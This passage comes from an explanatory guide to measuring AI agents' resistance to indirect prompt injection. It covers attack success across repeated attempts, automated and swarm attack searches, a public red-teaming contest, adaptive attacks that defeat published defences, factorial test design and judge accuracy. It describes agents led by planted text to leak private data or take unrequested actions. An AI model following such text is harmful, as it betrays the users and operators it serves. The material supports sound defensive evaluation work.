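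The model is long out of date, but the method is still sound. Testing on held-back tasks keeps the testers from reporting an attack that works only on the examples they practised on.

CAISI also tried five attacker goals 25 times each, because a model can respond differently to the same input. Average attack success rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over 25 attempts.

### The chance of at least one success

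Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. It fails with chance 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, all k of them fail with chance (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a malicious report works on the bug-report assistant 1% of the time. Ten reports give the attacker a 9.6% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give 63%. Filing a report takes almost no effort, so the operator should focus on the hundred-report figure.

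The formula overestimates the success rate in CAISI's own results. With p = 0.57 and k = 25, it predicts almost certain success, but the measured rate was 80%. This is probably because 57% is an average over scenarios that differ. If attacks always failed in a fifth of the scenarios and succeeded 71% of the time in the rest, the average success rate would be 57% for a single attempt and 80% for 25 attempts. The formula applies to one scenario with its own p, so using an average overstates the danger whenever p varies between scenarios.

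Attempts can also affect one another. The formula understates the danger if the attacker learns from each failure, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed. It overstates the danger if an operator notices forty strange reports and blocks the account. If the model always gives its most likely output, sending it the same text again usually produces the same result.

### Automated search

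Assessors can use a search program to simulate an attacker who learns. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a framework that does this for Gemini models. The test agent can read and send email, and its conversation history contains private information, such as the user's passport number. The user asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the private information to the attacker.

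Google uses three search methods. Two of them use the probability that an attack will succeed, which an outsider usually wouldn't have, and the third uses only the model's replies. Google then tests the finished attack on many conversation histories. The attacker doesn't know what the user has said, so an attack that works on only one history is of little use.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) test a much stronger search against current models in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. Their attacker consists of 16 agents in eight teams, and each agent can test up to 20 candidate attacks, for a maximum of 320. The agents post notes for their teammates and can look up the best candidates that any team has found.

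In each of the 100 scenarios, the attacker wants one harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a blood pressure reading while the user books a tutoring session. The goals were deliberately harmless, since a model may refuse to steal a password because it recognises theft, and that refusal would be little evidence of whether it follows instructions in a tool result.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted best. It withstood the first 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and all 320 in 66%. If attacks had kept succeeding at their early rate, it would have withstood all 320 in about 74%, so the attackers may have improved, though with 100 scenarios the difference could be due to chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood all 320 attempts in only 10% of scenarios, and the open-weight Kimi K3 in 1%.

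In the tests behind those figures, Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacker. When three smaller Gemini models attacked it, it resisted them in 99% to 100% of scenarios through 150 attempts. An assessor with only the smaller models would have reported a nearly perfect score for a model that a stronger attacker could get past in a third of cases. A configuration can therefore become less resistant without anyone editing it, because the attackers' models improve.

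Google had turned off the protections that normally surround its models, so the results describe the models, not Google's products. In a smaller comparison with those protections on, the researchers' search used a weaker attacking model and succeeded within 25 attempts on 6 of 80 AgentDojo cases against Gemini 3.6 Flash.

### The public competition

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In most of them, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user a final answer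 that didn't reveal it.

Participants breached every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Resistance was related more to a model's family than to its score on a hard science test. The relationship with test scores was weak and could have been due to chance.

The 0.5% covers every attempt, including participants' clumsy first tries. Participants eventually succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) against Claude Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The per-attempt rate may be useful to an operator who expects a few opportunistic attacks, but the per-scenario rate is more relevant to one who expects a persistent attacker. Successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate for every model, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

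The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker can therefore develop attacks on a strong model and expect them to work on many weaker ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that contests are especially useful for models that already resist known lists of attacks.

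Several features made the attackers' job easier than usual. They could see the whole conversation before the point of attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked for vendors' filters to be switched off, and most models ran without extended reasoning. However, each attacker could use only one piece of text and the agent had only one turn, so nobody could build up an attack over several exchanges. The organisers judged each attack once, and many failed when rerun on the model they had originally beaten.

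Kurakin and colleagues say that human testing on this platform is now close to saturation, since under 1% of its attacks succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But that figure comes from replaying a fixed set of attacks from the competition, so it doesn't show how the same people would do if they could try again against the newer models.

### Goals close to the user's task

All of these tests vary the attack, but a test can also miss a weakness because it gives the attacker the wrong goal. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, suspected that models learn to reject requests that plainly abandon the user's task while accepting small, wrong changes to it. In one of their banking examples, the user asks the agent to set up a recurring payment. AgentDojo's own goal for the attacker is to change the password, while the near-target goal is to make the same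 payment to the same person start one day late.

Gong and colleagues generated such goals for AgentDojo and checked that each was possible and really was wrong. They gave every model the same plain instructions, with no attempt to disguise them or adapt them to the model. These are the attack success rates with one attempt and with up to three:

| Model | Fixed goals, one attempt | Fixed goals, three | Near-target errors, one attempt | Near-target errors, three |
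| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 2.3% | 13.7% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7% | 4.4% | 13.1% | 27.6% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 1.6% | 9.6% | 21.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 1.5% | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 7.5% |

On fixed goals, most of these models perform similarly. On near-target errors, attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about four times as often as against Claude Opus 5. The 0.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol probably represents one success in about 130, so the exact value is unreliable, but no plausible error would raise it to 13.7%.

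Each of the three attempts used a different instruction, and the formula works well here. With p = 13.7% and k = 3, it predicts 35.7%, and the measured rate was 32.4%.

The comparison somewhat favors the near-target attacks. They count as successful when the agent makes the wrong call with the right key details, while AgentDojo's fixed goals count only if the final state of the environment shows the harm, and some of those goals take several steps. The researchers also discarded near-target goals that a test model couldn't carry out when told to. They acknowledge the difference in scoring and do not claim that a near-target approach would help an attacker with a particular goal. GPT-5.6 Sol ran with reasoning off and Claude Opus 5 with low reasoning, which may account for part of the gap between them.

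Harmful errors close to the assigned task, such as a slightly larger payment, are usually less serious than theft. When the researchers tried to cause these errors instead, the rates with three attempts were lower, from 2.8% for Claude Opus 5 to 12.8% for GLM-5.3. But permissions protect least against these attacks, for example when a malicious report gets the bug-report assistant to apply the wrong label. An assessor who tests only for stolen files would miss them.

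### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks, choosing the method they thought most likely to work against each. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

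Two of the defences work through the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. Attack success was as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but above 95% against both defences with an automated search. The researchers saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without these defences. Litvak's domain rule for phishing failed less badly, because attackers could get around it only by meeting its condition.

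An attacker can still benefit from knowing how a defence works. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls, since those calls must have come from the untrusted text. A search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% of the time with information about how it worked. Detectors also missed most attacks. Three of the four tested let through more than 90% and the fourth let through 71%, although the attacker could see each detector's score, which a real attacker might not be able to do.

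People were still better than programs at that point. On a subset of the cases, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a contest with over 500 entrants collectively succeeded every time. The models in these tests are now at least a year old, and the benchmarks differ between defences, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences. They do show that a near-zero success rate from a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence for a defence that works by influencing the model's behaviour.

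Limits enforced in code have held up better, though the evidence is thinner. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy, with an attack written specifically for it. That attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the ordinary attack. According to the paper, this was one weak attack on one weak model, and the result may reflect the attack as much as Progent.

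*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations protecting secrets against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually broke. The one that held used ordinary code to check each response before the user received it, and it had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. A check like that suits secrets an operator can specify in advance, such as a password.

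### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders can fairly reply that few attackers will make hundreds of attempts on one target. Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks, which are presumably the most common kind. Better training also makes attacks harder. An attacker with 800 attempts per case got past the model that Chen and colleagues trained in fewer than one case in ten.

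Whether the extra effort deters anyone depends on what the attack is worth and how often the attacker has to repeat it. Hundreds of attempts are a lot of work for a wrong label on a bug report but very little for access to a company's private code. Reusing an attack on many targets also reduces the effort per target, and the competition showed that attacks on strong models can often be reused.

An attacker can also practise on a copy of the assistant. Anyone can read a public project's workflow file, including the prompt and the list of tools, and rent the same model. The attacker can copy this setup into a private project, find a report that works there, and send only that report to the real assistant. Two hundred malicious reports to the real assistant would be conspicuous, and the operator could limit how many one account may file, but practising on a copy avoids both obstacles. An operator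 should therefore not count the need for many attempts as protection unless some part of the configuration is hard to copy.

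## Testing several factors together

An attacker who practises on a copy of the bug-report assistant learns how one complete configuration behaves. An assessor also needs to know which settings cause that behaviour, because the developers will change some of them later.

### The configuration inventory

The assessor starts by writing down every setting that could affect an attack.

| Item | What to record for the bug-report assistant |
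| --- | --- |
| Model | The exact version, and settings such as how much reasoning it does |
| Prompts | The full text of the system prompt and of the request that comes with each report |
| Template | The message role that carries the report, the markers around it and any reminder after it |
| Tools | Each tool's description, and what its wrapper filters, shortens or rejects |
| Harness | Its version, its memory setting, and its limits on turns and spending |
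| Permissions | What the access token can reach, which network addresses are open, and which actions need approval |
| Triggers | Which events start the assistant, and who can cause them |

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that security claims include the model and harness versions, the permissions, the budget for running the model, and the exact trust boundary, which separates what the operator trusts from everything else.

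A model's name may not identify it exactly. Nguyen and colleagues give the precise revision of every open-weight model they tested in INFUSE, but they list GPT-5 and several other commercial models only as "latest". Providers can change which model that label refers to, so someone who repeats the test next year may get a different model.

A paper's security guarantees can also apply to a different configuration from the one it tests. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a defence that checks each tool call just before it runs. Their guarantees apply to a strict version, but all their experiments use a looser one that can restore a call after one of the checks has blocked it. They disclose this, but readers who look only at the headline results could miss it.

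### Counting the runs

Suppose the developers are choosing among four system prompts, three templates, three tool sets, two harnesses and two permission settings. A full factorial design tests every combination, or 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 configurations. If the assessor has 100 task pairs, each combining an ordinary report with an attacker's goal, and runs each pair five times, the design requires 500 runs per configuration and 72,000 in all.

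The cost depends on the length of the runs. Rashidi spent under $0.36 on 460 short runs with two small models, and at that rate 72,000 runs would cost about $56. INFUSE typically caps the cost of a run at $1.50, and at that limit 72,000 runs could cost $108,000.

The alternative that needs the fewest runs is to pick a baseline and change one factor at a time. The assessor compares the baseline with three other prompts, two other templates, two other tool sets, one other harness and one other permission setting, which takes 10 configurations, including the baseline, and 5,000 runs. Rashidi's study worked this way, although the design is labeled factorial in one of its figures.

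Testing one factor at a time cannot reveal interactions, and its results depend on the baseline. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) show this outside security in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*. They tested an agent with every combination of three tools for translating mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Adding a search tool to the model with no tools raised the share of faithful translations from 19.75% to 33.0%. Removing the same tool from the agent with all three lowered the share only from 60.5% to 58.75%. Someone who tested only removals from the full agent would therefore conclude that search was nearly useless, even though it helped the bare model considerably.

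The same could happen with the bug-report assistant. If the baseline token gives access only to the public project, no attack can steal private files under any of the four prompts. The assessor might then conclude that the prompt doesn't matter, even though it might matter a great deal with a broader token. Similarly, in Litvak's phishing experiment, the same cautious wording helped under one system prompt and hurt under another.

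Zhang and colleagues also took care that changing one factor did not change another. They kept the agent's instructions identical in every configuration and changed only the block of text that lists the tools. An assessor who rewrites the system prompt for each tool set can't tell whether the prompt or the tools caused a difference in results.

### Fractional factorial designs

A fractional factorial design tests a subset of the combinations, chosen so that the most important effects can still be separated. In the simplest case, each factor has two options. The assessor keeps the two most different options for the prompt, template and tool set, and codes each factor's options as −1 and +1. Five factors give 2⁵ = 32 configurations, of which the assessor tests only the 16 whose five codes multiply to +1. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used this design to study five changes to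 the training of small language models.

Each option of each factor appears in 8 of the 16 configurations, alongside a balanced mix of the other factors' options. The test takes 8,000 runs, and every run contributes to every comparison, so the estimate of the prompt's effect compares 4,000 runs with another 4,000. Changing one factor at a time would take 3,000 runs, but each comparison would use only 500 runs against 500.

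The drawback is that some effects cannot be told apart, which statisticians call aliasing. Because the five codes always multiply to +1, the product of any two codes equals the product of the other three. The interaction between prompt and template is therefore mixed with the three-way interaction among tools, harness and permissions. If interactions among three or more factors are small, the 16 configurations are enough to estimate the average, the five main effects and the ten two-way interactions. Testing only 8 of the 32 configurations would mix main effects with two-way interactions, so the assessor might attribute to the template an effect that comes from combining a particular prompt and harness.

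Higher-order interactions may not be small in security tests, because the chance of harm is the product of the chances that an attack gets through each stage. For example, a better prompt reduces harm only if the permissions would let through some of the requests the attack causes.

The assessor can avoid much of this problem by measuring the stages separately. Live attacks measure how often the model follows planted text, and a script like those in *ceLLMate* tests what the permissions allow. Removing permissions from the factorial design halves the 144 configurations to 72. This is less reliable if the permission setting changes the model's behaviour, such as when a blocked call makes it try another route, so the assessor should still run some complete configurations.

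A subset of the configurations can also keep all the original options. The average, the main effects and every two-way interaction for the assistant's five factors add up to 41 numbers to estimate (1 + 9 + 31), which takes at least 41 of the 144 configurations, or 20,500 runs. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tested a subset of this kind, made up of 167 configurations of document-retrieval software. This allowed estimates of every two-way interaction, but their precision was uneven because some combinations of settings appeared only once and others seven times.

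Estimating many interactions between factors risks overfitting. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components on a question-answering task. A statistical model with ten interaction terms overfitted the 32 results, and a simpler model with only main effects did better on the standard criteria.

Testing only a fraction of the combinations may also leave out the configuration that the developers want to use. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested 8 of 16 combinations, then added the one predicted to be best from the main effects, which was not among the 8. The assessor of the bug-report assistant should add the configuration that the developers plan to deploy, and probably the one predicted from the results to be most vulnerable.

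### Paired runs, clean runs and repeats

When comparing two configurations, the assessor should run the same task pairs on both. Suppose attacks succeed on 20 of 100 pairs with the old template and 12 of 100 with the new one. If the two sets of pairs were unrelated, the 95% interval for the 8-point difference would run from about −2 to 18, so the improvement could be due to chance. If both templates were instead tested on the same pairs, and 11 attacks succeeded with both, 9 with only the old template and 1 with only the new one, the interval would narrow to about 2 to 14, because differences in difficulty between pairs would no longer add noise.

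Nguyen and colleagues used a paired test to compare two harnesses on 90 attacks that had earlier succeeded against GPT-4o-mini. On Claude Code, 22.2% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 17.8% on Codex CLI, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52).

Every configuration also needs clean runs, without any attack, to measure its ordinary utility. If the 100 pairs combine 25 reports with four attacker goals, five clean runs of each report add 125 runs per configuration, or 18,000 for all 144. A small set of clean runs gives only a rough estimate of utility. INFUSE ran each of its 40 tasks once per model without an attack, so a utility of 62.5% represents 25 of 40 tasks and has a 95% interval from 47% to 76%.

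Repeated runs of a pair add less information than new pairs. With n runs in all, m repeats of each pair, and a correlation ρ between repeats of the same pair (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always match), the results are worth about:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs.

With 500 runs (n), 5 repeats of each pair (m) and a correlation of 0.6 between repeats (ρ), the effective sample size is 500 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 147. If repeats always match, it is 100, the number of pairs.

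The assessor could therefore run each pair once, which cuts the full factorial design from 72,000 runs to 14,400. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) similarly ran each of its 144 configurations once. The assessor should still repeat a few pairs to show how much the results vary. In Rashidi's study, GPT-4o-mini called no tools in one run of a scenario and three in another run of the same scenario, although the settings were chosen to make its output as repeatable as possible.

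### Intervals and the bound after no successes

Attack success rates need intervals, particularly when they are low. If no attack succeeds in n runs, the estimated rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. With a true rate p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

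(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. The true rate could therefore be as high as 0.6% after 500 independent runs with no successes, or 10% after 30. Li and colleagues had no successes when they searched for attacks on PACE aimed at 30 targets outside the agent's authority. For zero successes in 20 runs, the rule gives 15%. Rashidi reports 16.1% for the same result, using the upper end of a Wilson interval, which has a different formula and works well for rates near zero.

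The rule is easy to misuse when runs resemble one another. Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, tested 28 models with 1,068 attacks each, and six models had no successful attack. Treating the attacks as independent gives an upper bound of 0.28% on the success rate for each of those six. But the attacks are 12 versions of each of 89 texts, and a model that resists one version probably tends to resist the others. If only the 89 texts count as independent, the bound is 3.4%. Either bound applies to attacks like the ones tested, and an attacker who learns from repeated attempts may do better.

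Detecting a difference between two configurations also takes more runs than most assessors expect. Rashidi calculates that each condition needs 28 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 25%, but his study had 20. By the same formula, detecting a drop from 10% to 5% takes about 430 independent runs per configuration.

### Recording where each attack stopped

An attack can fail because the model resisted it or because the model never saw it. The assessor should record how far each attack got through the five stages from report to harm. Here are invented results for two configurations of the assistant, with 500 runs each:

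| Furthest point reached | Configuration A | Configuration B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model never read the planted text | 10 | 210 |
| The model read it and did not follow it | 440 | 240 |
| The model followed it, but the harness blocked the action | 25 | 25 |
| The action ran, but nothing leaked | 10 | 10 |
| The private file leaked | 15 | 15 |

Both configurations have an attack success rate of 3%. In A, the model read the embedded text in 490 runs and followed it in 50 of them (10%). In B, it read the text in 290 runs and followed it in 50 (17%). The model in B seems easier to mislead, so its attack success rate could rise once someone fixes whatever kept it from reading more of the reports.

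Rashidi separates cases where the model resisted an attack from cases where the attack never reached it, but he infers which happened by counting tool calls. If the attack text was in the second tool's result and the agent made two calls, he assumes the agent read it. This can be wrong because agents don't always call tools in the expected order. In one of his scenarios, the agent went straight to the third planned tool. A more reliable method is to put a harmless identifying code in each planted text and search the model's logged inputs for it.

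Some runs fail before the model does anything. In INFUSE, 972 of the 41,824 attack runs recorded no call to a model. An assessor should rerun such runs, or at least report them separately, since they provide no evidence about resistance to the attack.

A run that stops early may also be a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues describe agents that stopped because they believed a planted rule or error message, which is what an attacker trying to disrupt the work would want. Other agents stopped because they lacked a tool or the environment had a real fault. In an earlier set of runs, the judge labelled 100 as refusals, and in 98 of them the agent did not complete the user's task. The assessor should record refusals and completed tasks separately, because a good result is an agent that ignores the planted text and still finishes its work.

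### Three ways to score a run

The assessor can score a run by checking its final state, applying rules or using a model judge. Scoring by final state, as AgentDojo does, misses attempts that the harness blocked and harms that nobody thought to check for.

Rules match patterns in the record of the run. Rashidi counted an attack as successful if the attacker's address, file path or other target appeared in a call that takes an action. Such a rule can detect attempts that fail, but it may miss an action in an unexpected form or flag a harmless coincidence.

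A model judge, like the one in INFUSE, can recognise partial compliance that no rule anticipated, but it makes mistakes.

In INFUSE, the judge and the checks for concrete traces gave different results in 10.8% of runs. In about three quarters of those, only the judge flagged a compromise. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 50 disagreements by hand and found that the most common reason was that the agent had begun to pursue the attacker's goal without leaving the expected trace. When only the checks flagged a compromise, the agent had usually done something ordinary that happened to match a pattern.

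For the bug-report assistant, the final state is the best measure of theft, and the record of calls shows where each attack stopped. A judge is useful for less clear-cut questions, such as whether a public reply misleads people.

### How far to trust the judge

The main judge in INFUSE was GPT-4o-mini. To check it, three people labelled 219 runs without seeing its verdicts, and at least two people labelled each run. The published rates are consistent with this table for 215 of the runs:

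| | People: compromised | People: not compromised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge: compromised | 36 | 15 |
| Judge: not compromised | 24 | 140 |

The judge agreed with people on 176 of the 215 runs, or 82%. That looks good, but most runs were not compromised, and a judge that always answered "not compromised" would have agreed on 72%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

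The judge labeled 51 runs compromised and people labeled 60, so chance alone would produce agreement in (51 × 60 + 164 × 155) / 215² = 61.6% of cases. Kappa is therefore (0.819 − 0.616) / (1 − 0.616) = 0.53, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

Nguyen and colleagues took the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which caught 95% of the compromises, compared with 60% for the single judge. The majority verdict agreed with people at a kappa of 0.92, while the people agreed with one another at 0.85.

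The sample somewhat exaggerates the single judge's weakness. The researchers drew 100 of the 219 runs from those on which the three judge models had disagreed, so hard cases are overrepresented. On a larger set of 2,996 runs, the three judge models produced similar overall attack success rates, from 18.4% to 19.5%, and ranked the tested models similarly. A single judge may therefore be good enough for a rough ranking, but not for deciding what happened in a particular run.

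The judge's errors matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose the assistant's true compromise rate is 1%, and the judge catches 60% of real compromises but wrongly flags 2% of the other runs. The measured rate would be about 2.6%, and roughly three quarters of the flagged runs would be false positives. With so few flagged runs, a person can read all of them, along with a random sample of the rest to look for missed compromises.

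### When a budget limit looks like robustness

The spending limit explains Claude Sonnet 4.6's low attack success rate in INFUSE, which was 3.2% according to the judge. The benchmark capped each run at 20 to 60 turns and $1 to $3, depending on the task. An expensive model presumably gets fewer turns for the same money than a cheaper one, so it has less opportunity to find the planted text or act on it.

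Other results in the benchmark point to the same problem. When no attack was present, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 62.5% of tasks, compared with 92.5% for GPT-5. The checks for concrete traces found successful attacks in 11.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs, more than three times the judge's figure. For 16 of the 19 models, however, the judge's figure was higher than that from the checks. Six models had lower attack success rates than Claude Sonnet 4.6 by those checks.

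An assessor can detect this by recording why each run ended and looking first at the clean runs. If clean runs often hit the limit, the limit is too low to test resistance, and the assessor should raise it. Dropping the runs that hit the limit would introduce a different bias, because an attack can make a run longer. But if the operator will deploy the assistant with the same limit, the protection is real, and the assessor should list the limit in the inventory with the other settings.

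### What published studies have varied together

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 vary more than one factor when testing injection attacks, but most combine models with attacks rather than with developers' choices. Sakib and colleagues tested every combination of 13 models, four environments and two payload locations, which let them calculate worst-surface risk. Rall and colleagues ran all 1,068 attacks against each of 28 models, using one agent that searches the web and can read company data. Attack success rates ranged from 0% to 72.4% and showed no clear relationship with model size. The researchers ran each attack once per model, and because they used only one agent, the study doesn't show whether another agent design would change how the models rank.

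*After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) studied attacks in which the attacker first plants something that takes effect later. The planting succeeded about 13% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 94% against a Qwen model, a gap of 81 points. The most and least effective of eight ways to frame the attack differed by only about 15 points. This suggests that the choice of model matters more than the framing, although the size of each gap depends on which models and framings the study included.

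Studies of defences more often add layers in a fixed order. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested seven models, now well out of date, in this way. Average attack success fell from 73.2% with no defence to 41.0% with a content filter, 23.4% with guardrails added, and 8.7% with a third layer added. The filter seems to help most in percentage points, with a drop of 32.2 compared with 14.7 for the third layer. But the third layer stopped 63% of the attacks that were still succeeding when it was added, compared with 44% for the filter. These four configurations don't show what the third layer would do alone. Testing all eight combinations of the three layers would show this.

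*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) did test every combination of two defences. One split the work between an agent that reads email but has no tool for sending it and a second agent that can act. The other passed on structured fields in place of the email's full text. For two of the scenarios, with 360 attacks between them, the results were:

| | Full text | Structured fields |
| --- | --- | --- |
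| One agent | 100% | 10.0% |
| Two agents | 0.6% | 0% |

The undefended agent's 100% attack success rate results from how the researchers selected the attacks. They first ran 22,899 attacks on that agent and kept only the 649 (2.8%) that succeeded. A rerun without defences would probably give less than 100%, and the experiment doesn't show whether any of the discarded attacks would have beaten a defence. The interaction between structured fields and splitting the work is also hard to interpret. Structured fields cut attack success by 90 percentage points with one agent and 0.6 points with two, mainly because splitting the work had already stopped almost all the attacks.

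Li and colleagues tested combinations of PACE's components on 1,167 paired cases. Most of the security gain came from checking each call's effects against what the user had authorised, while the component that can restore or repair blocked calls limited unnecessary refusals. These results help in designing the defence, but because all the components belong to one system, they give little evidence of how PACE would interact with a different system prompt or harness.

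None of these studies crosses the system prompt, template, tools, harness and permissions. Shah's experiment on debugging agents crossed eight models with three prompt conditions, varying only one of these five factors. Wei and colleagues come closest on harnesses, reporting that the harness's effect depends on the attack channel. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, skill files were 10 points more dangerous than emails on OpenClaw and 12.5 points less dangerous on Nanobot, an interaction of 22.5 points. But this interaction is calculated from four rates, so it combines the chance variation in all of them. The published percentages suggest 40 scenarios per channel on OpenClaw and 24 on Nanobot, which would give a standard error of about 18 points. Detecting an interaction of that size reliably would take about five times as many scenarios.

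## What a published robustness score refers to

Before choosing a model, most operators will look up a percentage that its developer or a testing company has published rather than run thousands of attacks themselves. The percentage is reported as the model's score, but testing a model for indirect injection requires other software to deliver the hostile text. The score's usefulness for the bug-report assistant depends on what that software was.

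### The model, the protected model and the product

A score can refer to a bare model, a protected model or a finished product. An assessor connects a bare model to a test harness with no protection beyond the model's own training. A protected model runs with its developer's safeguards, such as a classifier that reviews what the agent does. A finished product is one that a customer has configured. For the bug-report assistant, the product includes the company's system prompt, the tool wrappers, the access token and the rule that lets any stranger start a run.

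Anthropic's post on browser agents reports the share of attacks that succeeded against four of its models, with and without its safeguards. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and each score is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts.

| Model | Model only | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
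| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards, which Anthropic developed after the first preview of its browser extension, removed 80% to 86% of the successful attacks, depending on the model. Attacks succeeded less often against Claude Sonnet 4 with these safeguards (2.0%) than against the newer Claude Opus 4.5 without any (8.0%). A company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 4.5 might not get the safeguards, and should then expect a rate closer to 8.0% than to the 1.4% measured with them.

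None of these figures describes the product as a particular customer has configured it. One customer might let the agent open any website while it is logged in to the company's email, and another might limit it to a single supplier's catalogue.

### What Anthropic reports

A system card is a document in which a developer describes the safety tests it ran on a model. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates prompt injection results by setting, number of attempts and use of safeguards, according to the technology site VentureBeat. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When the agent used a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

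The bug-report assistant reads reports through a tool and doesn't use a screen, so neither result fits it well. A tool-use result would be the closest match, and Anthropic also tests tool use separately from coding, computer use and browser use.

The best-known figure for Claude Opus 5 pools several settings. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card's results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the public competition. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that the benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. This benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had almost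 no room left to improve.

The card also reports an attack success rate of zero for Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes the model as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. By the 3/n rule, zero successes in 129 independent scenarios are compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%. That bound applies only to scenarios and attackers like those in the test.

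Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports agent tests run in Claude Code and in computer-use settings, without the additional safeguards Anthropic applies in production. Opus 5.5 performed about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection evaluation reported, although Anthropic also found it more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. These results are for the model and Anthropic's harness alone. A customer who uses Claude Code with auto mode also has a classifier, while a customer who uses the model for the bug-report assistant has neither the classifier nor the harness.

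Anthropic reports in the Opus 5 card that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, its chat product, than through the API with no system prompt, because the product's system prompt contains safety instructions. Those requests came from users rather than from planted text, so the size of the effect may not carry over to injection.

### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two kinds of injection result. In an internal test built on GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, the share of indirect attacks that failed rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra, so the success rate fell to about one eighteenth of its earlier level (from 3.77% to 0.21%). On a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,810 attacks collected in its 2026 competitions, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell to about one third of its earlier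 level (from 27.0% to 8.5%).

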